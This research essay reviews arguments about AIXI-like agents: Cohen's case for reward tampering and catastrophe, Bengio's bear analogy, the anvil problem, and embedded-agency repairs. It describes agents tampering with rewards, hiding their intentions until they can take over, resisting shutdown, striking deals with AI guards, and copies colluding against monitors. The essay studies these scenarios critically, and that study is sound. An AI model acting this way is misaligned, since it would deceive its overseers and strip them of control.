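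People might also use other AI systems to guard against the agent, but Cohen expects this to fail if the guards are reward maximisers too. The more advanced agent could offer to take over and secure maximum reward for all of them if they raised no alarm. Two evenly matched agents would also have reason to cooperate, since a system for deflecting comets would protect both their reward signals. Designers could reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen thinks this balance would collapse as soon as either gained an advantage, for example by winning the trust of the people they both advise.

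The argument about guards leaves out the possibility that the agent making the offer would have no reason to keep its promise once it controlled everything. A guard that foresaw this could do better by warning people and collecting its ordinary reward.

### From a protected signal to catastrophe

An agent that has confirmed the proximal model tries to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible. Like any wireheaded agent that could lose its reward, it has reason to deal with people who might interfere, and then with less likely dangers. Cohen gave the example of a comet when an interviewer suggested that the agent could just seal itself in a room with its slips of paper.

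Suppose the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing to receive the maximum reward for the next million years. If more energy would reduce that chance to one in ten million, the agent will take the energy, because its goal gives it no reason not to. In the University of Oxford article, Cohen says that it would use the energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors". This would leave no energy for people to grow food.

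One reader accepted that an advanced agent might intervene in its reward but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The reader had a point, because the argument also needs three conditions that the numbered list does not include:

- The agent must plan far ahead. Cohen says openly that the argument concerns long-term planners.
- Using resources must cost the agent nothing in reward. AIXI's equation contains no charge for energy, and a designer who subtracted one from the reward would be sending it through the channel that the agent now controls.
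- Expansion must make the signal safer on balance.

The last of these conditions could fail. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is an improvement of nine in ten million. If the construction project were more likely than that to wreck the signal by accident, the agent would do better not to start it. So the claim that the agent will always want more energy is too strong.

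This limit would not necessarily protect people. An agent that people can still switch off faces a risk far greater than one in a million, so it would gain a lot from taking away that ability. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that people would lose control than that they would starve.

One of the interviewers asked whether the danger comes from the agent's fear of interruption, whichever model it believes. Cohen answered that the fear and the model both matter. An agent that believes the distal model might also seek power, but it would use it to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means improving the world. If its reward came from a person reporting how satisfied they were, a takeover might well make that person less satisfied, which would give the agent a reason for restraint that it would lack if it believed the proximal model.

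Cohen does not extend the argument to only moderately capable agents. If an agent that cannot take over the world does something visibly wrong, people will switch it off, so tampering is a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. Good behaviour by weaker agents is therefore little evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

### Cohen's estimate of the risk

In an essay for a prize competition, Cohen used the six assumptions to argue that the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI is above 35%, given that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The essay lists routes to survival and gives each a deliberately generous probability. It then adds these probabilities as if no two routes could overlap, which is also generous.

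| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments outlaw dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A smaller group stops everyone from deploying them, without using a dangerously advanced AI | 15% |
| A smaller group does so with a dangerously advanced AI that breaks one of the assumptions | 13% |
| Almost nobody ever runs such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Every agent that careless developers run happens to break an assumption | 10% |
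| **Total** | **61%** |

The remaining 39% is the estimated minimum risk. The last route has a low probability because it requires every such agent to violate an assumption, so a single exception is enough for disaster. Cohen was less confident about each assumption individually. In the essay, Cohen allows up to a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents will not plan rationally about what to learn. Cohen also allows a 25% chance that at least 35% of them will have a large bias against the proximal model, and a 30% chance that at least 30% will find the test too costly.

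The result depends heavily on the last route. If its probability were 49% instead of 10%, the total would reach 100% and the calculation would no longer establish a minimum risk above zero. Survival would still not be certain, because the routes could overlap.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gave an early estimate of about 5% for the risk of catastrophe by 2070. It multiplied the probabilities of six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, beginning with the development of capable planning systems and strong incentives to use them. Six steps with a probability of 60% each multiply to less than 5%, so moderate doubt about every step produces a low risk. Cohen's version instead assumes catastrophe unless something prevents it, and any route to survival that it doesn't list counts as zero. One commenter on the essay pointed out this difference.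 Some of the gap between 5% and 39% may therefore come from the format rather than from disagreement about AI.

Other commenters objected to how Cohen presented the case. In the essay, Cohen called peer review a certificate of validity and said the underlying paper deserved attention because it had passed. Several replied that reviewers mostly filter out poor or uninteresting work and rarely check an argument thoroughly. Another noted that the essay's title could suggest that reviewers had approved the probabilities, when they had seen only the argument. A more favourable reader thought the work was useful mainly as a challenge to very low estimates of the risk.

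### The bear and the fish

Bengio and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against building highly capable agents at all, and propose a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. They compare such an agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards its tricks with fish. Once the bear grows up and understands its own strength, it can simply take the fish.

In a computer, the fish is a number in a memory location. Whatever task the agent performed in the past, a high number appeared there each time it succeeded. An agent that understood this could write the number itself. It would then receive the maximum reward at every step, even when it would otherwise have failed at a task or had none to do. To keep receiving that reward, it would have to prevent people from switching it off, so it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. Bengio and colleagues cite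 evidence from 2024 that leading AI models were capable of weak forms of reward tampering in artificial test scenarios.

They write that tampering is the "uniquely *correct*" way for the agent to generalise from its training. This conflates two claims. The first is that secure tampering would earn more reward than anything else, which is true if the agent can achieve it and rewards keep arriving. The second is that the agent's past experience shows this, and the box and camera example counts against it. A high number arrived in memory after each success, but each success also involved doing what people wanted, so the agent's experience fits both explanations. In the 2022 argument, the agent needs an experiment to decide between them.

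An AI system that no longer receives rewards after its training cannot run this experiment. Cohen argues that a rational agent in this position would give weight to both models. In the example, it would guard a slip of paper with 1 written on it in front of the camera and devote vast resources to raising the number on the box.

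## The anvil problem: an agent that cannot represent its own hardware

Cohen's agent goes to great lengths to protect a camera and a slip of paper, but according to a well-known criticism, AIXI would not protect the computer it runs on. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces the criticism to a blog comment that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXItl, the version restricted to short and fast programs, would sooner or later drop anvils on themselves out of curiosity, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes.

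### From free actions to a falling anvil

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as inputs and returns percepts. None of them describes where the actions come from.
2. So no hypothesis contains an event that changes how the agent computes its actions.
3. Evidence only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has, so no experience can teach AIXI that such an event is possible.
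4. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best available action in every later cycle, whatever has happened to its hardware.
5. AIXI may therefore destroy its hardware if it suspects that doing so would bring reward.

More computing power would not remove the difficulty. AIXItl is computable, unlike AIXI, but it cannot represent itself either. It considers only programs of length at most $\ell$ that run for at most $t$ steps, and it needs roughly $t\cdot2^{\ell}$ steps to choose an action, so it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses.

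The last step of the argument needs another premise, because AIXI can predict that its reward will stop when the computer under the anvil breaks, even if it doesn't know that it runs on that computer. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI values an end to its percepts exactly as it values zero reward forever, so this prediction is all it needs to evaluate the outcome.

Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.9 a step. It thinks that the anvil will probably change nothing. It gives probability $p$ to a windfall, in which reward rises to 1 a step, and probability $q$ to ruin, in which reward stops for good. The windfall would gain it 100 and ruin would cost it 900, so it drops the anvil when

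$$100\,p>900\,q,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>9q$$

If the agent earned only 0.5 a step, it would drop the anvil whenever $p$ exceeded $q$. The dispute is therefore about the values of $p$ and $q$, which may both be tiny, and the five steps do not establish either one.

### Training the agent to fear anvils

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues for Yudkowsky's claim in a dialogue between Rob B and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who keeps proposing ways to save it.

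Xia first suggests a scanner that reads the agent's transistors and adds the results to its percepts. Rob B replies that AIXI would learn only to predict the scanner's output. Even with a perfect map of the chips that store its present memories, it would still assume that its later actions will come from correctly updating on those memories.

Xia then proposes training. Hutter had suggested that a person watch the agent and press buttons to reward or punish it. The trainer could lower the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift an anvil, and raise it when AIXI backs away from a volcano. AIXI is superb at spotting patterns, so after eight dangers it should recognise the ninth. Rob B has three objections:

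- AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly. If it expects them to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it expects no punishment and ignores the danger.
- Small punishments do not outweigh a large hoped-for reward. If AIXI suspects that there is a heap of reward at the bottom of a cliff, it may jump to find out. To deter it, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and fear of that punishment could then dominate everything it does.
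- AIXI would notice that the trainer's hand moves towards the button before each punishment. It could go near the cliff when nobody is there, and would discover that nothing happens.

The experiment at the unguarded cliff works the same way as Cohen's slip of paper. The punishments are evidence about a button, and an agent that investigates will find it. This is a good reason not to rely on punishment forever. But punishment could keep the agent intact for a while, and that would be enough if AIXI learned in the meantime to predict what happens to broken machines.

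Rob B thinks that it never would. Xia suggests adding a special DEATH symbol that nothing else can follow, or letting the programs halt. Rob B answers that a program which reproduces AIXI's history and then halts is always longer than some program which reproduces the same history and continues. AIXI has no experience of halting that would favour the longer program. Bensinger compares this to a person who keeps getting burned and cut by a toaster in implausible ways. Those injuries give the person little reason to think that using the toaster again will end the universe.

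This shows that AIXI assigns a lower probability to ruin than to business as usual, but not that it assigns a lower probability to ruin than to a windfall, which would also be unprecedented and take extra bits to describe. If the two descriptions are equally long, $p$ equals $q$ and the agent that earns 0.9 a step leaves the anvil alone. It would drop the anvil only if the windfall program were at least four bits shorter than the ruin program.

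Ordinary experience should also give AIXI evidence that destroying its hardware would be ruinous, since an agent with a broken motor gets less done and earns less reward. Bensinger replies that AIXI might expect total destruction to differ from partial damage, like people who believe that a brain injury impairs the mind but death sets it free. One reader objected that AIXI should weigh such a hypothesis much better than people do, because a program that treats one lump of matter specially has to be longer and so gets less weight. Another answered that every program to which AIXI gives substantial weight already singles out that lump, since AIXI's percepts come from it and its actions go into it. Nobody in the exchange calculated any program lengths, which also depend on the choice of universal machine. So Bensinger gives good reasons to think that AIXI could destroy itself, but does not prove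 that it would.

### What the defenders' replies leave standing

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil, according to Cole Wyeth, who has argued the point with him. For most of history, people believed in an immaterial soul, and they mostly got along fine. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had also talked to Hutter described how this might work for AIXI. The agent would see its own limbs through its camera, much as people see their own hands when they write, and so build a model of its body.

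On this reply, AIXI's picture of itself is wrong, but the mistake does not lead to disaster. The human example shows that dualists can survive, but people are also protected by pain, an inborn wariness of heights, and their parents. One reader of the dialogue remarked that without constant precautions, their own children would have been maimed or killed long ago.

People also learn from the deaths of others because they assume they are the same kind of thing. AIXI could watch an anvil crush an identical machine and learn nothing about the end of its own percepts, which would continue. A commenter suggested connecting several such agents so that each could read the others' observations and rewards. When an anvil hit one, the rest would read garbage from it. The simplest explanation of all their data might then be that all the agents' bodies, including the agent's own, work the same way.

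Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on drafts of Bensinger's posts. One argued that any learner, whether or not it understands its own algorithm, may drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is a bad idea. The specialist also disputed the claim that AIXI has no hypotheses about damage to its chip. Suppose the damage swaps two actions from cycle 718 onwards, so that when the agent outputs "left", its right arm moves. An environment that swaps two actions in this way is computable, and AIXI already considers every computable environment.

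That is correct for any damage that a program could describe. But AIXI can only represent a change in what happens to its choices, not a change in how it makes them. Bensinger made a similar distinction when a reader argued that AIXI's hypotheses already include any computer program that can reason about itself as part of the physical world. He replied that AIXI can consider every account of what the physical world is like, but not every account of which thing in that world it is.

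Other commenters thought the anvil problem had little to do with self-knowledge. Trial and error is dangerous in any world where some mistakes are irreversible, which mathematicians call a non-ergodic environment. An agent that understood its own hardware perfectly could still drink poison without knowing what it was. These commenters thought the agent needs prior knowledge of the main dangers, as people have by instinct. They did not dispute the first four steps, but explained the fifth differently.

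Bensinger answered by distinguishing errors an agent makes because it has seen too little from errors it makes because its starting probabilities are biased. Every agent makes mistakes out of ignorance, but AIXI's supporters present it as the ideal learner precisely because it is supposed to be free of bias. Experience reduces ignorance, whereas a bias of this kind might be permanent. The distinction is sound, but it matters for the anvil problem only if AIXI would still predict the wrong percepts after the right sort of experience.

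### Wyeth's repair

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about what AIXI would learn if someone put electrodes in its "brain", until they found that they had been assuming different definitions of AIXI. AIXI's equation determines what the agent does only after histories it could have produced itself. Tampering creates histories containing actions that AIXI would never have chosen, so someone has to specify separately what the agent does after those.

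The obvious extension takes the recorded actions as given and plans the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing a video game badly. You learn nothing about the game's rules from the friend's blunders. Similarly, such an agent treats the actions the electrodes caused as somebody's poor choices and learns nothing about electrodes.

Wyeth's alternative works as follows:

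1. The agent ignores its record of past actions and keeps only its percepts.
2. Starting from the first cycle, it recalculates what AIXI would have chosen each time, given those percepts. In symbols, $a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_{<t},e_{<t})$, where $e$ stands for percepts and $a^*$ for the recalculated actions.
3. It feeds the recalculated actions into its hypotheses in place of the recorded ones.
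4. Its percepts include a view of what its body did. If the view doesn't match the recalculated action, hypotheses in which the world altered the action gain probability.

In this invented example, engineers hold a magnet to the chip in two of four cycles.

| Cycle | Magnet | Recalculated action | Recorded action | Arm seen on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 | Yes | Left | Right | Right |
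| 3 | No | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Yes | Right | Left | Left |

The recorded actions match what the camera shows in every cycle, so an agent that relies on them sees nothing odd. The recalculated actions differ from what the camera shows when, and only when, the magnet is present. An agent that uses them can learn that magnets near this chip change what its arm does. Xia had proposed the same kind of barely safe tampering in Bensinger's dialogue, and the repaired agent can learn from it.

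With enough such experience, the simplest hypotheses would include the physics of the chip and predict that crushing it corrupts every later action, possibly with zero reward forever. In the earlier calculation, this tampering raises $q$. The agent never concludes that its choices are physical processes, but it would protect the chip to keep earning reward, roughly as a player looks after the cable on a controller.

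Wyeth also proved an equivalence. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $f$ be a corruption rule that gives the probability of each action the body might take when the agent chooses a particular one. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that first alters the agent's action according to $f$ and then responds as $\mu$ would. Then

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

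The left side is the expected total reward of the repaired agent, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, when $f$ corrupts its actions. The right side is the expected total reward of ordinary AIXI, whose actions are not corrupted, in a world whose rules include the corruption. If $f$ is computable, that world is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI can learn about it like any other.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired agent avoids the anvil, because the agent, like ordinary AIXI, can fall into a trap it has not yet learned about. The proof reduces a special problem about self-knowledge to the general problem of irreversible mistakes, which the commenters already thought was the real difficulty. It also largely answers Bensinger's worry about permanent bias, at least for damage that shows up as altered actions.

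Wyeth argues informally that the theorem would lead to safe behaviour under two conditions. The machine must approximate AIXI very well, and engineers must teach it about the outside world and tamper with it harmlessly before they give it powerful actuators. A weaker approximation would often choose worse actions than AIXI, even when nobody interferes. It might come to see its own earlier choices as corrupted, and Wyeth has not been able to prove what it would do then.

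An agent that understood its chip well enough might also conclude that the chip moves the arm regardless of what the agent chooses, and that the agent is only a spectator. Wyeth expects AIXI to avoid this conclusion, because physics could not predict an uncomputable agent's actions with certainty, while the recalculated actions would fit every time. This is less reassuring for real machines because their actions are computable.

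A more direct repair would abandon the first step of the anvil argument and let the hypotheses explain actions as well as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. In one very simple world, the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, yet for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose such sequences itself. The problem arises because joint AIXI reserves some probability for the history ending. Rescaling the remaining probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment that keeps responding.

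### Two opposite predictions from one model

People use AIXI to argue both that a superintelligence would fight to stay switched on and that it would smash itself out of curiosity. Both ideas appear in *The Problem with AIXI*. Rob B expects AIXI to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. He also says Omohundro's argument for a fear of death applies to agents without AIXI's dualism, and that dualist agents are not plausible candidates for a dangerous superintelligence because they would be bad at improving themselves.

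The two predictions assume different values for the probability that AIXI assigns to losing its future reward if its hardware fails. The takeover example set the risk of shutdown at 2% a step, while the anvil argument takes AIXI's estimate of the danger to be close to zero. Neither figure follows from AIXI's equation, because both depend on the agent's experience and on the choice of universal machine.

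| | Favours self-protection | Favours self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of damage | Reward stops for good | Reward continues or rises |
| Experience so far | Damage has cost the agent reward | The agent has survived every risk it took |
| Present reward | Near the maximum | Far below the maximum |
| Range of rewards | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |

The last row concerns deliberate rather than careless self-destruction. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. These would give an agent a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

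A single agent could also behave in both ways, depending on the threat. AIXI will have seen people withhold reward many times, so it has good evidence that they can do it again. But it has never seen its own processor fail permanently. If operators have switched it off and on again, the next percept arrived as usual, perhaps with a jump in the clock time, so each restart is evidence that shutdown is harmless. An AIXI-like machine might therefore defend its reward wire fiercely but take little interest in its power supply, at least until it worked out that people could switch it off and never restart it.

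One reader of Bensinger's dialogue saw no great danger in a suicidally foolish AIXI because it would only waste money. That waste gives its owners a strong reason to correct the fault, and the correction brings back the other danger. Wyeth's agent protects its chip because it has learned that interference spoils its actions. An engineer who opens the case to change its program also interferes. If the agent expects the change to reduce its reward, it has the same reason to stop the engineer as to avoid the anvil.

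## Self-knowledge, self-improvement and other agents

The anvil problem is one of several objections that arise because real agents are part of the world they act on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant introduce these objections with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, a common comparison for AIXI. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, she can alter herself, and she may meet other agents like her. AIXI describes how someone like Alexei should act. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory for embedded agents like Emmy, and say that nobody has one.

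Many accounts of AI risk are about agents like Emmy. In these accounts, an AI system rewrites its own code, becomes smarter, and uses that intelligence to rewrite the code again. It copies itself onto thousands of computers, and the copies cooperate. It meets a rival system and strikes a deal at people's expense, as Cohen expects AI guards to do. AIXI cannot represent itself doing any of these things, so results about AIXI don't support or refute these accounts without further argument.

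### What the model leaves out

AIXI learns because its prior gives some weight to the true environment, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. An agent that meets this condition eventually predicts correctly the results of the actions it actually takes. AIXI gives no weight to an environment that contains a second AIXI, so it has no such guarantee there, and two AIXIs could play the same game forever without learning to predict each other.

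Adding the missing opponent to the hypothesis class does not solve the problem. Suppose two players each keep a list of strategies the other might use. Player 1 works out the best response to her list, but player 2's list may not include it. If player 2 adds it, his best response may change to one that player 1's list lacks, and so on. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google conclude that a solution has to be a fixed point, a hypothesis class that already contains the best responses of the agents that use it.

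AIXI also cannot represent rewriting itself, because its definition assumes that it will always choose actions by the same calculation. As a model, it could describe the end result of self-improvement but not the process by which an agent reaches it.

Giving an agent knowledge of itself creates new problems. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of its taking the $10 is zero, and calculating the expected payoff of the $10 requires dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that reasons by logical proof. It proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and therefore takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never does take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. With enough time to search, the agent always finds this proof. AIXI avoids this problem only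 because it never predicts its own actions.

### An opponent who reads the agent's code

Nate Soares of MIRI devised a game that AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, cannot win. Two robots, Rob and Omega, meet in a small simulated world. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if Rob has visibly committed to dropping its cargo. Omega checks this by reading the first eight slots of Rob's memory, which must hold a simple program that will drop the cargo.

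A short hard-coded program can make this trade. If Rob runs AIXItl, it can never make the trade, however many times it plays the game. AIXItl controls only the slot that holds its next action, but Omega tests the slots that hold AIXItl's program. Soares concludes that once AIXItl runs inside the world, it is not superior to every other program with the same limits on length and running time.

In a more realistic version, nobody reads any code. Rob and Omega each get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. If Rob exploits Omega's cooperation, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. Rob can find the exploit only through a long computation that heats up Rob's processor, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. Over 100 rounds, a robot that stays cool earns 200 points. AIXItl earns 100 because it tests a vast number of programs before every action and so always runs hot.

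Readers suggested giving AIXItl access to its own program. One proposed running it inside a larger program that temporarily lets it choose Rob's entire memory and then restores AIXItl from a backup. Soares had anticipated the general idea and answered that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Little would be known about an agent that chooses its own source code, including whether its replacement would still have a model of the world.

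Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur in practice. A person whose doctor demanded a particular brain scan before providing treatment would usually fail to produce it too, because people can't rearrange their neurons at will and can at best direct their attention. Wyeth suggests that an inner AIXI-like agent could similarly choose which computations an outer layer performs, and that this would be enough to match human performance.

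The problem could arise more often for software than the comparison with people suggests. Anyone with access to an AI system's files can copy them, inspect them and run them in a test, and two AI systems could show each other their code to make a promise credible. Wyeth's suggestion about an inner agent is a better reply, although nobody has proved how such an agent would behave. Soares's games show that AIXItl would negotiate poorly in some settings, so people who fear deals between superintelligences need a different model to support that fear.

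### An agent that concludes its choices do nothing

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a machine approximating AIXI might come to doubt that its decisions affect anything. (Christiano's argument about hostile hypotheses in the universal prior is a separate one.) Imagine such a machine in an indestructible box, with one wire carrying its actions out and another carrying percepts in. The laws of physics are simple enough for it to infer. Two hypotheses then predict its percepts perfectly:

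- In Model 1, the agent's choices set the voltage on the output wire, and physics determines everything else.
- In Model 2, physics determines everything, including what the computer in the box sends down the wire. The agent's choices, as inputs to the hypothesis, have no effect.

Model 1 has to specify exactly where and how the choices enter the physical world. Christiano supposes that this takes 10,000 extra bits, which makes Model 2 more probable by a factor of $2^{10{,}000}$.

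Model 2 predicts the same reward whatever the agent does, so it has no influence on which action scores highest. If Model 1 were the only alternative, the agent would behave normally. But many hypotheses are of intermediate length. One is Model 2 plus a rule that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs a certain 19-bit string. If the rule takes 100 bits to state, this hypothesis outweighs Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9{,}900}$. The agent tries the string, gets nothing, and moves on to the next such hypothesis. Its behaviour is erratic because absurd hypotheses like these determine its actions.

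Some readers replied that these hypotheses would cancel out, since for every rule that rewards a string there is another that penalizes it. The cancellation would have to be almost perfect. If the penalizing rule is one bit longer than the rewarding one, half of the rewarding rule's weight remains, which still outweighs Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9{,}899}$. Christiano calls exact cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". Wyeth expects that doubts about whether actions matter will cancel out, which is right for Model 2 but doesn't address the intermediate hypotheses.

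Wyeth mainly replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as a free input, so explaining where they come from gives a hypothesis no advantage. This is correct, but the 10,000 bits specify where the actions take effect. The number of bits needed for that varies with the setting. As one reader pointed out, if the world just echoes the agent's output, "it repeats what I send" is far shorter than a simulation of the universe. Model 2 may also fail for exact AIXI because physics cannot reliably predict uncomputable choices, but this problem does not apply to real machines.

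A real machine might escape this problem because it cannot simulate a universe that includes its own computer. It can therefore check Model 2's predictions about the output wire only occasionally, but Model 1's almost every time, and each unchecked prediction counts against Model 2. Christiano considers this a fragile defence because it depends on the agent failing to realise that its outputs come from a physical computation. An agent that could observe its own hardware would probably realise this.

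The argument is a good reason to doubt that a close approximation of AIXI would work inside a well-understood universe. But there is little reason to expect existential despair in a machine with a rough, local model of the world, because "when I send this signal, the arm moves" may be one of the shortest useful rules in that model.

### Whether a causal decision-maker would lose out

AIXI treats its action as coming from outside the world, so it considers only what the action would cause. Philosophers call this causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action that an agent would most want to learn it had taken.

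The two theories disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other does, so two causal agents defect and get 1 each. Now let $p$ be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. An evidential agent cooperates when

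$$3p>p+5(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx71\%$$

Two exact copies with evidential reasoning would therefore cooperate and get 3 each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a smarter bargainer could also exploit a superintelligence with the wrong decision theory. The bargainer might understand it well enough to credibly threaten mutual destruction and demand a large payment. Wyeth replies that a superintelligent causal agent could anticipate this and keep its code secret, or build a successor that nobody could exploit. People therefore don't have to solve every problem in game theory before they build such a system.

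Wyeth also suspects that a causal agent would do well against an opponent who predicts it by simulating it, since the agent couldn't tell whether it was the original or the simulation. Newcomb's problem shows how this might work. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the simulation, leaving the $1,000 costs it $500 on average and yields the original an expected $500,000. But this works only if the simulation cares about money that only the original will receive. AIXI values only its own future percepts, so this reply doesn't work for AIXI unless its goal is changed.

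These objections concern how well an AIXI-like machine would fare against other machines. They give people little reason to feel safe, since an agent that a rival superintelligence could exploit might still easily outmanoeuvre humans.

### Letting the agent predict its own actions

Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, uses the universal prior to predict the whole history, including its own actions. After a history $h$ and a proposed action $a$, it gives hypothesis $i$ the probability

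$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

where $w_i$ is the hypothesis's starting weight and $\nu_i(h,a)$ is the probability it gave to that history followed by that action. An action therefore counts as evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it. In the twin dilemma, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that both twins are cooperators or both are defectors. Ordinary AIXI expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, because its own choice leaves the odds about its twin at even. Joint AIXI expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

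The drawback is that the agent's own behaviour can now confuse its learning, as in Wyeth and Hutter's simple world where the reward always equals the action. The history is a string in which each reward bit copies the action bit before it, such as 00 11 11 00. Ordinary AIXI only has to find this copying rule because it doesn't have to predict the actions, whereas joint AIXI has to predict both actions and rewards with the same hypotheses.

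On action sequences where it fails to learn the rule, the probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts shrinks to zero. The probability ordinary AIXI assigns never falls below the copying program's initial weight, which would be 1/1,024 if that program were 10 bits long.

Only uncomputable sequences can cause this failure, but joint AIXI's own choices may be uncomputable, so Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. The rescaled version learns deterministic environments but has not been shown to learn environments that involve chance, and they think the proof is unlikely to extend to those. The failure result is a warning about one way of embedding AIXI, but it does not prove that the agent would fail in use.

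### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A different repair addresses the grain of truth directly. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A halting oracle, for example, can tell whether any ordinary program will stop. It cannot do this for programs that consult it. That would require a more powerful oracle, which would have the same limitation, and so on without end. An agent that depended on such an oracle would again be more powerful than anything in its hypothesis class.

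A reflective oracle breaks this sequence. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than $q$?" about machines that consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly $q$. If it says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed.

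Researchers at MIRI used reflective oracles in 2015 to define reflective AIXI. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a machine with such an oracle can compute, and the agent itself is such a machine. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, puts a universal prior on this class. Each agent in a group faces a subjective environment that consists of the shared world and the other agents' policies. This environment is also in the class, so reflective AIXI can represent other agents as powerful as itself.

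Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could produce ever better approximations to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. It still assumes that computation is unlimited and that every agent consults the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and theorists have no agreed way to choose one. For example, if two drivers must pick the same side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are equally consistent, so a shared oracle can build in an agreement that real strangers would have to reach themselves.

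Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It picks the action that looks best given how it predicts it will behave afterwards, rather than searching the whole tree of futures as AIXI does. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted policy, and the agent learns to expect these improvements. Catt and colleagues proved that its performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that its own policy is among those it considers. Later work used reflective oracles to satisfy that assumption.

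Catt and colleagues also assumed a condition on the agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take, which they conjectured would hold in all reasonable cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing a universal machine, and so a prior, for which Self-AIXI never reaches its best policy. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, even if it has a grain of truth. An agent can wrongly believe that a good action leads to disaster and never learn otherwise, because it never tries the action.

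### Agents that reason about their likeness to others

The most ambitious repair is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. They treat their own actions as evidence, as joint AIXI does, but unlike joint AIXI they have a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues secure this with either a reflective oracle or a new construction, a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. The agents must give every possible action some probability, so they avoid Emmy's division by zero.

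The universal prior leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. As a rough measure, the degree of similarity between an agent and its environment is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

$$S\approx K(\text{agent})+K(\text{environment})-K(\text{both together})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description, and the approximation leaves out a constant. For example, an agent might take 1,000 bits to describe and an environment containing its twin 1,200, but the two together only 1,300, because the program they share has to be described only once. This saves 900 bits, so the prior gives this universe about $2^{900}$ times the weight it would have if agent and environment were unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some such link exists for every choice of universal machine.

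As a result, these agents can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma without communicating. The researchers see this as a promising way to coordinate large numbers of AI systems built on the same model. The same ability could equally help copies of a system collude against people who had set one copy to monitor another.

The convergence guarantee is only that each agent comes close, in the long run, to the best policy according to its own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions it has never taken. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse, because the agent may take any departure from habit as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. For any deterministic policy, however poor, some set of beliefs makes it look optimal. Forcing the agent to explore would correct such beliefs, but could also lead it to do something irreversible.

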